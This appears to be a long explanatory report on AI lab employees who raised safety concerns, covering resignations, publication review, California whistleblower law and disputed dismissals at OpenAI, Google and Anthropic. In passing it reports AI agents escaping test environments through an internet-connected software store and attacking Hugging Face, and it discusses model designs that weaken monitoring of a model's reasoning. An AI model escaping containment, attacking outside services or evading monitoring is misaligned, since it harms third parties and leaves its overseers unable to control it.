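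Leike explained his reasons on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. For months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling to get enough computing power for its research. Over the previous years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised fifth of computing power and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests.

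Most research managers think their team deserves more resources, but Leike's complaint carries more weight than most such complaints because OpenAI had publicly named a figure and he gave up a senior post when he spoke. It is still one person's view of leaders he had argued with, and it is better evidence about his own team than about safety work elsewhere in the company. In terms of the research on silence, his team does not seem to have lacked psychological safety, since Leike had told his superiors what he thought and they had disagreed.

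Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The next day Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted a longer reply for himself and Altman. He wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks, had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and would have to keep improving its safety work as models became more capable, but he did not mention computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying this would help it reach its safety goals.

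Brockman wrote in his post that making advanced systems safe would require care about what they are connected to while they train, and that it would be fine if meeting the safety bar delayed releases. Two years later, in 2026, OpenAI executives told two worried employees that tests had to move fast to meet a release date, and the agents escaped through a software store that was connected to the internet.

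### When the concern takes the form of a paper

Besides wanting their company to act on a safety concern, researchers often want to publish their findings so that outsiders can check them and other labs can learn from them. Most companies first require a publication review, in which managers, lawyers and sometimes the communications department approve the text. Some review is reasonable, as even its critics usually accept.

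The best-known dispute over publication review began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The paper argued that training the models used a lot of energy, that they absorbed prejudices from text on the internet, and that people would mistake their fluent output for understanding. A manager approved the paper, and she and her co-authors submitted it to a conference. Google then told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google authors.

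Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave two reasons in an email to staff. He said the authors had sent the paper for review only a day before the conference's deadline, though Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored too much relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and on what terms, and said she would leave on an agreed date if Google would not tell her. Google said it accepted her resignation immediately, but she said it had fired her.

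Dean's complaint about the missing research may have been fair, since authors do overlook contrary work, but it seems incomplete as an explanation. Colleagues said papers often passed review on short notice. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Taking Google's name off a paper also protects the company's reputation, which may be a legitimate aim, but does not fix the paper's argument. The conference's independent reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021.

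Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had that year introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", such as the analysis of faces or emotions and the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing these topics. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. In one case, a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems.

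At OpenAI, Miles Brundage gave a milder account. He had advised the company on how ready it and the world were for very advanced AI, and he left in October 2024. He wrote that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's writing from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the policy, but "for me the constraints have become too much". OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. His complaint is the most believable of these because he conceded so much, but he also claimed the least, since he did not accuse the company of hiding any particular result.

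In December 2025, WIRED cited four people close to the matter who said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in a message to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he said people expected OpenAI to build solutions as well as publish research on the problems, because it was releasing the technology. A spokesperson said OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of the team's research, which also covered possible disruption.

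Dean had made a similar point about Gebru's paper, which he thought dwelt on harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them. It is sensible to advise authors to discuss such work, since readers want to know what can be done, but making it a condition for publishing is dangerous because the worst problems are often the ones that nobody yet knows how to solve.

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules for mainly commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that the company now delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and required authors to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Google had freely released the research behind today's language models in 2017, and rivals such as OpenAI built their products on it. Some researchers described a different motive.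 One said DeepMind was unwilling to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad next to a rival's, and another said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked such papers and said authors had to give the affected company time to fix a flaw before publishing. DeepMind said the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

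### Quality, secrets or bad news

Reviewers rarely say they are suppressing a result, and may not think they are. Readers can usually learn more from the changes reviewers request than from the reasons they give.

| Purpose of the review | A typical objection | What the author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | The study miscounts something or ignores contrary research | Correct it and publish |
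| Protection of secrets | A passage would help a competitor or an attacker | Cut the passage, or wait until a set date |
| Suppression of bad news | The finding makes the company look bad | Nothing, short of changing the finding or the tone |

Another way to test a review rule is to ask whether it would treat the same paper differently if the result were the opposite. Le Roux's experience suggests that Google would not have asked Gebru to withdraw her paper if it had praised large language models while overlooking just as much research, though one researcher's papers are a small sample. A six-month wait for every paper that could help a competitor would pass this test, but an instruction to strike a positive tone fails it, because a researcher whose paper is already flattering doesn't need to be told.

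Selective review can mislead the public even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a lab's economists complete 20 sound studies, ten of which find that AI helps workers and ten that it harms them. If reviewers approve all ten favourable studies but only five of the others, outsiders conclude that the evidence is two to one in AI's favour. The reviewers might have had a plausible excuse for each refusal.

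For that reason, individual cases seldom settle the question. In the economists' case, Cunningham's complaint is plausible but hard to check, because no specific study that OpenAI refused to publish has been publicly identified. A lab could check its own review process by recording every paper that staff submit, whether the findings are favourable to the lab, and how long approval takes. If favourable papers wait three weeks and unfavourable ones eleven, the reviewers are probably judging more than quality. None of the labs is known to publish such a record.

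If the engineer wrote a paper on her lab's monitoring, quality reviewers could fairly ask how she had counted the unwatched tests, and security staff could make her remove the names of the machines. They might also ask her to wait until the lab had closed the gap, since an attacker could learn of it from the figure alone. That request would be reasonable if it came with a date, because otherwise the lab could delay the paper indefinitely by never fixing the monitoring.

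## Were employees dismissed for raising safety concerns?

Suppose the engineer tells her manager about the unwatched tests, and the lab dismisses her a month later. She will probably think the lab dismissed her for complaining. The lab will give another reason, and it could have dismissed her for both reasons.

OpenAI has had three public disputes over dismissing people who had raised concerns about safety or security. Each time, it said it had dismissed them for misconduct. The public evidence does not prove retaliation in any of the three cases, but it does not clear OpenAI either, because most of the facts that could settle the matter are in the company's own files.

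### How a California court would test the claim

Under Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code, an employee must first show that a protected disclosure, meaning a report for which the law forbids punishment, contributed to her dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. If she succeeds, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate reasons independent of the report.

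The employee has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, while the employer needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. California juries take "clear and convincing" to mean that a fact is highly probable. If a jury finds that the engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the lab would have dismissed her anyway, she wins, because 60% is not highly probable.

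The California Supreme Court confirmed this test in 2022, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. He complained to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later dismissed him, saying he had missed his sales targets. A federal judge threw out his case because he had not shown that PPG's explanation was false. The California court held that he did not have to, since he could have missed his targets and still lost his job partly because of the complaint.

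The test helps only employees whose disclosures the law protects. Section 1102.5 covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for a safety researcher. It doesn't cover warnings about lawful dangers or disclosures to outside safety groups. A lab can therefore dismiss someone for raising a safety concern without breaking this law, so an employee could lose in court even if she is right about why she was dismissed.

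Managers rarely write down that they are punishing a critic, so judges and juries infer the motive from circumstances, starting with timing. Since 2024, California law has presumed a link between a report and any action the employer takes against the employee within 90 days, though the employer can rebut this. If an engineer complains once in two and a half years at a lab, a dismissal on a random date has only about a 10% chance of falling in the 90 days after the complaint. But a safety researcher who raises a concern every month is always within 90 days of the last one, so timing reveals much less about why the lab dismissed that person.

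Written rules help an employer defend a dismissal if they existed before the dispute, covered what the employee did and were known to staff. Giving consistent reasons also helps. If a manager blames poor performance and the company's lawyer later blames a leak, a jury may conclude that the first explanation was untrue. An employer that says very little when it dismisses someone can avoid contradicting itself, but it then has no record from the time to show a court.

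The most useful evidence is often how the employer treated other people who did the same thing. For example, a lab might say it dismissed an engineer for copying test logs to her own laptop, not for her safety complaint. A court can ask how many colleagues also copied logs. If the lab dismissed nine of the ten colleagues who did, her complaint probably made little difference, but if it dismissed none of them, the complaint probably mattered a lot. Unlike a court, a journalist cannot order the company to hand over these records.

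### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. The Information first reported the dismissal in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or most important technical secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and HR gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI dismissed him some months later, he said, it told him the memo was the reason he was being dismissed instead of warned again.

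The alleged leak concerned another document. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) recalls that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He told Patel that he had wanted their comments, had checked the text for sensitive material, and had followed normal practice at the company. When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company had already made that timescale public.

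OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. It also rejected his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner says the company told him that the memo contributed to his dismissal. Even if he remembers correctly, he would have struggled to win under section 1102.5, because weak security is usually not illegal. The section does protect reports to board members.

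OpenAI's case would depend on the brainstorming document. A company can dismiss someone for a minor leak, so showing that the text was harmless would not settle the question. It would matter more whether colleagues had sent similar drafts to outsiders and kept their jobs, as Aschenbrenner implied. OpenAI dismissed a second researcher over alleged leaking at about the same time, which could mean it was treating such cases alike, but little is public about what that person did. Aschenbrenner may also have lost his job partly because of office politics, which a court would treat as neither a leak nor a protected disclosure. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Aschenbrenner did not sign the staff letter that demanded Altman's return.

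### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior executive who had opposed its plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. She had warned that the mode would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), in which the campaign group Demand Progress summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

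KFGO, an American radio station, reported that OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI also told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The law could be more likely to protect her warning than Aschenbrenner's memo. Many laws cover the sexual exploitation of children, so she might reasonably have believed that poor safeguards would break one of them. It is less clear how section 1102.5 applies to a product the company has not yet launched.

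OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal is also easier to separate from the warning than an alleged leak would be, because leaked material may be the safety concern itself. A court could examine whether this executive had discriminated against a colleague without considering erotica. It would look at who complained and when, what the investigators found, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other managers after similar findings.

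None of those facts is public. OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger if her colleague complained before she criticised adult mode, and much weaker if the complaint came only afterwards. California employers have to take reasonable steps against discrimination, so OpenAI could not lawfully ignore a genuine complaint just because the person accused had also criticised its products.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

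Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had all worked on AI safety for years before OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. In July 2025, all three co-authored a paper arguing that monitoring this reasoning can help people detect dangers, but is imperfect and could easily stop working. Wang, a program manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

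On 1 September 2026, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra reportedly used a design that improved its performance but left less of its reasoning visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak about its model designs and began looking for the source, according to the Free Press Journal, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

Later that month, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected that the three had passed details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at Redwood Research. Some of the three had turned on automatic message deletion in their chats with him, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*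 (2026).

OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October, and the Journal reported it the same day. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work". The three later wrote that they had not given the news to the press.

On 7 October, an OpenAI research leader sent staff a memo about the dismissals. NPR saw the memo but did not name the leader, who "strongly" agreed with what the three had recommended and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. The next day, the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep its promises to outside auditors, avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

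OpenAI responded in a public statement on 9 October, saying an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

### What each of them heard

The three describe different conversations with the company.

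| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still working out |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them |
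| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak learned of the decision in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior people supported it.

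Wang said she could not tell the executive's messages from her own because they were mixed together. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and again asked the IT department to remove her access. If that is accurate and the email was the main reason for her dismissal, OpenAI punished her for a mistake she had reported herself. Colleagues might then hide their own mistakes, as staff in the less open hospital units seem to have done.

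OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that contact with the group was at least part of the case. That fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard. OpenAI could reduce this apparent conflict by publishing what it told each of them, though privacy may be a reason not to.

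### Where the two accounts conflict

Both sides accept that the three talked to outside safety researchers and that OpenAI had authorised some of that contact. It had appointed Korbak to deal with METR and let Redwood Research, where Greenblatt worked, examine its records. Both sides also say that models should stay monitorable and that outside evaluators should have access.

OpenAI and the three employees disagree about whether the employees broke a rule. OpenAI calls its policies clear. The employees wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be sincere. A general rule against sharing confidential information may clearly cover the design of a new model but leave unclear how much context employees can give an investigator the company has invited in.

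The word "confidential" could explain some of the disagreement about what they shared. A document can still be confidential with every technical secret removed. Balesni could truthfully say that he never shared the company's intellectual property, while OpenAI could truthfully say that he sent confidential material outside. But *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports a broader denial from the three, who say they never shared any of OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. That can be true only if the documents Balesni shared contained nothing confidential or OpenAI had authorised him to share them.

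Nobody outside the dispute knows what the messages to Greenblatt contained, which written policies applied, or who gave The Information its story. The three deny being the source and say the article undermined their effort to get several companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. They also mention a rumour that someone had shared a memo meant for the board. They wrote that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

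The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Suppose 80% of employees who leak use them, but so do 50% of innocent safety researchers, who tend to worry about security. An investigator who thought someone was 10% likely to have leaked should raise that to only about 15% after finding the setting turned on. If company policy banned the setting, however, the company could dismiss someone for breaking that policy without proving a leak. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app, according to EconoTimes, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

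It is also unclear whether OpenAI asked anyone else to unlock a phone. Many people presumably knew how Astra worked. If the security team checked only those known to worry about monitorability, rather than everyone who had the leaked details, the three were suspected partly because of their opinions. That could happen without any wish to punish critics, because an investigator looking for the source of an alarming article naturally starts with people known to be worried.

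### How strong is the case for retaliation?

Several facts support the three. Korbak says OpenAI gave him one vague reason and put nothing in writing. Two of the three had helped to investigate an incident that badly embarrassed the company. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns, and said he did not expect it to. But employers often refuse to discuss dismissals, on legal advice or to protect privacy, so OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that it has no specific concerns.

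Other facts support OpenAI. The investigation reportedly began with a suspected leak, not a complaint from the three. Their main opinion was also not unusual at the company. They quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in their letter, and he had said publicly that the ability to monitor models was fragile and getting worse. There is also no report that OpenAI dismissed the hundreds of employees who signed a petition on pacing AI development, a term Wang had coined. If OpenAI had wanted to remove people for holding such views, it could have dismissed many others. It might still have objected to how actively these three pursued those views.

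Balesni's fear for the relationship with METR did not immediately come true. Later in October, METR published weaknesses that it and Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a trial that summer. The trial had ended before the dismissals, so the report is not evidence that cooperation continued as before. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, a claim METR had not checked. The company also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to EconoTimes.

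In court, the three would first have to identify a protected disclosure. Korbak's own account could count against him. If OpenAI dismissed him for talking to METR, section 1102.5 would not protect him, because METR is a private organisation. His case would be stronger if he had also told executives that the agents' attack on Hugging Face might be a crime, and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. California's newer AI law might also cover an internal warning about catastrophic danger from someone in his job.

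If one of the three met that requirement, OpenAI could no longer rely on general statements. It would have to produce the policies, the messages and its records of how it had treated other staff, and show that it was highly probable it would have dismissed that person anyway. It would have to do this separately for each of the three, because proof that one had leaked a model design would not justify dismissing another for opening an email.

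Wang said that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Several such disputes in three years are a reason to examine each more closely, but some would occur even at a company that never retaliated. Suppose 300 employees raise safety concerns in a year, and the company dismisses 2% of its staff that year for unrelated reasons. About six of the 300 would lose their jobs for those unrelated reasons, and some would sincerely believe it was because they had raised concerns.

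### The questions from Congress

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November.

The lawmakers had no inside evidence about the dismissals, and they relied on press reports for their account of the phone inspections. But they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them, which is much of what a court would want to know. Constantin reported that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for speaking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answer could show whether these three were an exception.

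No answer from OpenAI had become public by early December. Individual members of Congress cannot force a company to reply, since that takes a subpoena, normally from a committee. A lawsuit could produce more evidence, but the public might never see it if the employees' contracts require private arbitration, as many technology companies' contracts do.

### Conversations that staff no longer risk

Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three, its vague explanation could stop other employees from having conversations that the company allows. Suppose the engineer wants to ask an outside researcher about the unwatched tests. The answer is worth $10,000 to her, and she would lose $750,000 in unvested equity if the lab dismissed her for asking. Asking is worth the risk only if the chance of dismissal is below about 1.3%.

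Before the dismissals, she might have put her chance of being dismissed at 1 in 1,000, for an average cost of $750. Suppose her lab then dismisses three of the 100 employees who regularly talk to outside safety groups and does not explain what they did wrong. If she cannot distinguish her conduct from theirs, she would naturally estimate her own risk at 3%. The average cost of asking rises to $22,500, so she says nothing.

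The lab could prevent much of this by explaining the rule. If it announced that it had dismissed the three for sending model designs through an unapproved app, the engineer would know her question was different, and her estimate might return almost to its starting point. A vague explanation mainly discourages careful employees, because anyone determined to leak a secret has already accepted the risk of dismissal.

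Balesni says he believed that senior people supported his outside work. If he was right and OpenAI dismissed him for that work anyway, colleagues can no longer rely on a manager's spoken approval. They will want written approval, which takes longer. During an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack, an outside expert might wait days for an answer that Korbak could previously have given by phone.

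OpenAI's requests to inspect employees' phones may have been lawful, depending on its grounds for suspicion. California generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages, but lets them request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The inspections could still have a wider effect, because a personal phone may also contain messages to a lawyer, a reporter or a government agency. An employee who has contacted any of them cannot easily unlock the phone in front of the security team, and refusing may look like an admission of guilt.

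### Why a lab may still have to enforce secrecy

OpenAI could not let each safety researcher decide what was safe to share. If 100 employees each make one such decision with a 99% chance of getting it right, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them reveals something harmful. Once a rival learns how a new model works, the leak cannot be undone. Good intentions offer little protection, because a spy who breaks into an outside researcher's phone can read everything on it.

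The company also had recent reasons to worry about spying. The Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room that executives used. Disappearing messages make spying harder to investigate because they leave no record to check after a suspected leak. A company facing lawsuits may also have a legal duty to preserve relevant messages.

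Outside evaluators also benefit from some secrecy. Labs let groups such as METR see internal records on the understanding that these groups will share the details only as agreed. If OpenAI believed its staff had passed extra material to evaluators in private chats, it might give those evaluators less access in future, and other labs might never give them any.

These are good reasons to have rules and enforce them, but not to make staff guess what the rules are. OpenAI may be unable to describe the alleged misconduct, because discussing a leaked design could confirm that it is real, and a public accusation could lead to a defamation suit. It could still publish its general policy without mentioning the three. A usable policy would name the outside groups staff may contact, the apps they may use, the information they must never share, and a person who can quickly answer questions about unclear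 cases.

The three asked for such a policy in their letter. OpenAI said in its 9 October statement that it agreed with their recommendations, but it is not known to have published any rules on contact with outside researchers since then.

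## When do employees criticise their employer openly?

Some lab employees say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. In September 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that AI had a more than one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade. There is no public report that Anthropic punished him. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the leading labs' policies on what their top researchers may post as largely "freewheeling". These researchers celebrate results, mock rivals and argue about the AI race under their own names.

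### Why a threat to leave strengthens a complaint

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving, so voice has more time to work.

Managers take a complaint more seriously if they think the employee might leave and they would be sorry to lose them. In the earlier example of a week's delay, refusing to extend the monitoring saves the engineer's lab $15 million on average. Suppose replacing an ordinary engineer costs $1 million. A lab that counts only its own money would let her go, even if she were certain to quit. But if 100 colleagues join her and each has a 20% chance of leaving, the lab expects to lose 20 people and $20 million, so extending the monitoring becomes cheaper than refusing. A single star researcher could have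 the same effect if losing him would cost $50 million and he were 40% likely to go.

The threat also has to be believable. The engineer's manager knows she would give up $750,000 of unvested equity by quitting, so he doubts she would leave. He would believe her if a rival offered to replace the equity. Curi reports that elite researchers get perks such as favourable vesting schedules, and that pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars for a few of them in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people.

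Hirschman also saw how exit could weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could switch to trucks. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the ones who switched.

### A petition that executives signed too

The largest group of lab employees to speak out together so far signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

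The statement had 1,273 verified signatures two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). It had 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The three researchers OpenAI later dismissed counted 394 signatories at that company. If the counts are comparable, about three in ten signatories worked there.

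Signing the petition took little courage, because employees who signed were agreeing with senior managers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition is therefore poor evidence of how labs treat people who oppose them.

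The petition may still have made later criticism easier. A worried employee can look up which colleagues signed, which corrects pluralistic ignorance, at least about the general question of pace. The petition also gave politicians something to cite. On 4 August, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for mandatory rules in a statement from his office (*STATEMENT*, 2026).

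### What staff say they changed

OpenAI staff told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had planned to give another $25 million to a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. Some researchers criticised the group openly, and by the end of September 2026 Brockman had dropped the plan. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

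OpenAI's positions changed after the criticism, but the public record does not show that the criticism caused the change. A spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate inside OpenAI" but said that the company's policy followed from what it saw in its own technology and how fast it was advancing. Other people close to the labs told Curi that, after the summer's security incidents and a political backlash, executives thought some regulation was inevitable and wanted to influence the details.

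The researchers' version gets some support from a source close to the Trump administration, who complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. The source had no reason to flatter the staff but may have wanted to embarrass the company. A White House official, however, called OpenAI an incredible partner. The donation is more convincing evidence of the staff's influence than the bills are, because one man made the decision and his own colleagues had attacked it. The bills had many other supporters and opponents, so the staff's share of the credit is harder to estimate. An internal message showing that an executive changed position to stop researchers from leaving would settle much of this, but none has become public.

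### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who left before any of his equity had vested, explained his resignation in seven posts on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces them. Coxon had spent three years training new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He said that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to be the first to build superintelligence, AI far smarter than people. He hoped that the labs could agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

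He revealed very little about Anthropic's work. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would make it do later. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that he disagreed with Anthropic's leaders about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race. A company has little basis for objecting to such a disagreement under a confidentiality agreement.

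The blogger paddo (2026) estimates in *I Agree With Jacob* that the posts drew 169 million views in five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Leike had revealed that his team was short of computing power, while Coxon mostly described how frightened his colleagues were.

Several of those colleagues confirmed it while still employed. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, wrote that Coxon was right and put the risk of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that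 "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Drake Thomas, who also works on safety at Anthropic, said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions, but it is not eccentric. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI. The survey question set no deadline, however, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that he also judged current models to be low-risk.

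Anthropic did not dispute the criticism. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan under which the company would keep building. He also proposed placing independent watchdogs inside the AI companies, and Altman and Elon Musk accepted the proposal, according to a CNN report quoted by Slashdot. paddo concluded that the two sides had never disagreed about the facts. That seems right about the danger, but it also means that Anthropic gave up little by tolerating the criticism. Hubinger had repeated in stronger terms something his chief executive already said in public, and he had not called for Anthropic to withdraw a particular model.

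### Resignations that told outsiders less

Coxon's resignation followed a series of others. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned and warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". He referred to the company only vaguely, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety, according to CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door*. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI that week, was more specific, writing in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT could give the company a reason to manipulate its users. The following month Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle" over how the company had handled a deal with the Defense Department, according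 to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

By mid-August OpenAI had also lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether someone left in protest unless that person explains why, because people also leave for better offers and family reasons.

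David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, did explain, in an essay in The Atlantic. The essay is in one respect more useful than Coxon's posts, because Robinson criticised how the company already worked, whereas Coxon was mainly worried about the future. Like Coxon, he published his criticism only after resigning, so his case cannot show whether OpenAI would have let an employee publish it.

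### What protects a public critic

Five things seem to make open criticism safer. The table compares Hubinger's position in September 2026 with the engineer's.

| | Hubinger | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Leads research that few people could lead | Valuable, but the lab can replace her |
| Numbers | Dozens of people in the industry agreed publicly | Nobody else has spoken |
| Rank | Head of alignment science | Works for a manager who may have chosen the monitoring |
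| Content | A personal estimate | A fact from internal logs |
| The employer's image | Says in public that AI could be catastrophic | Has never discussed its monitoring |

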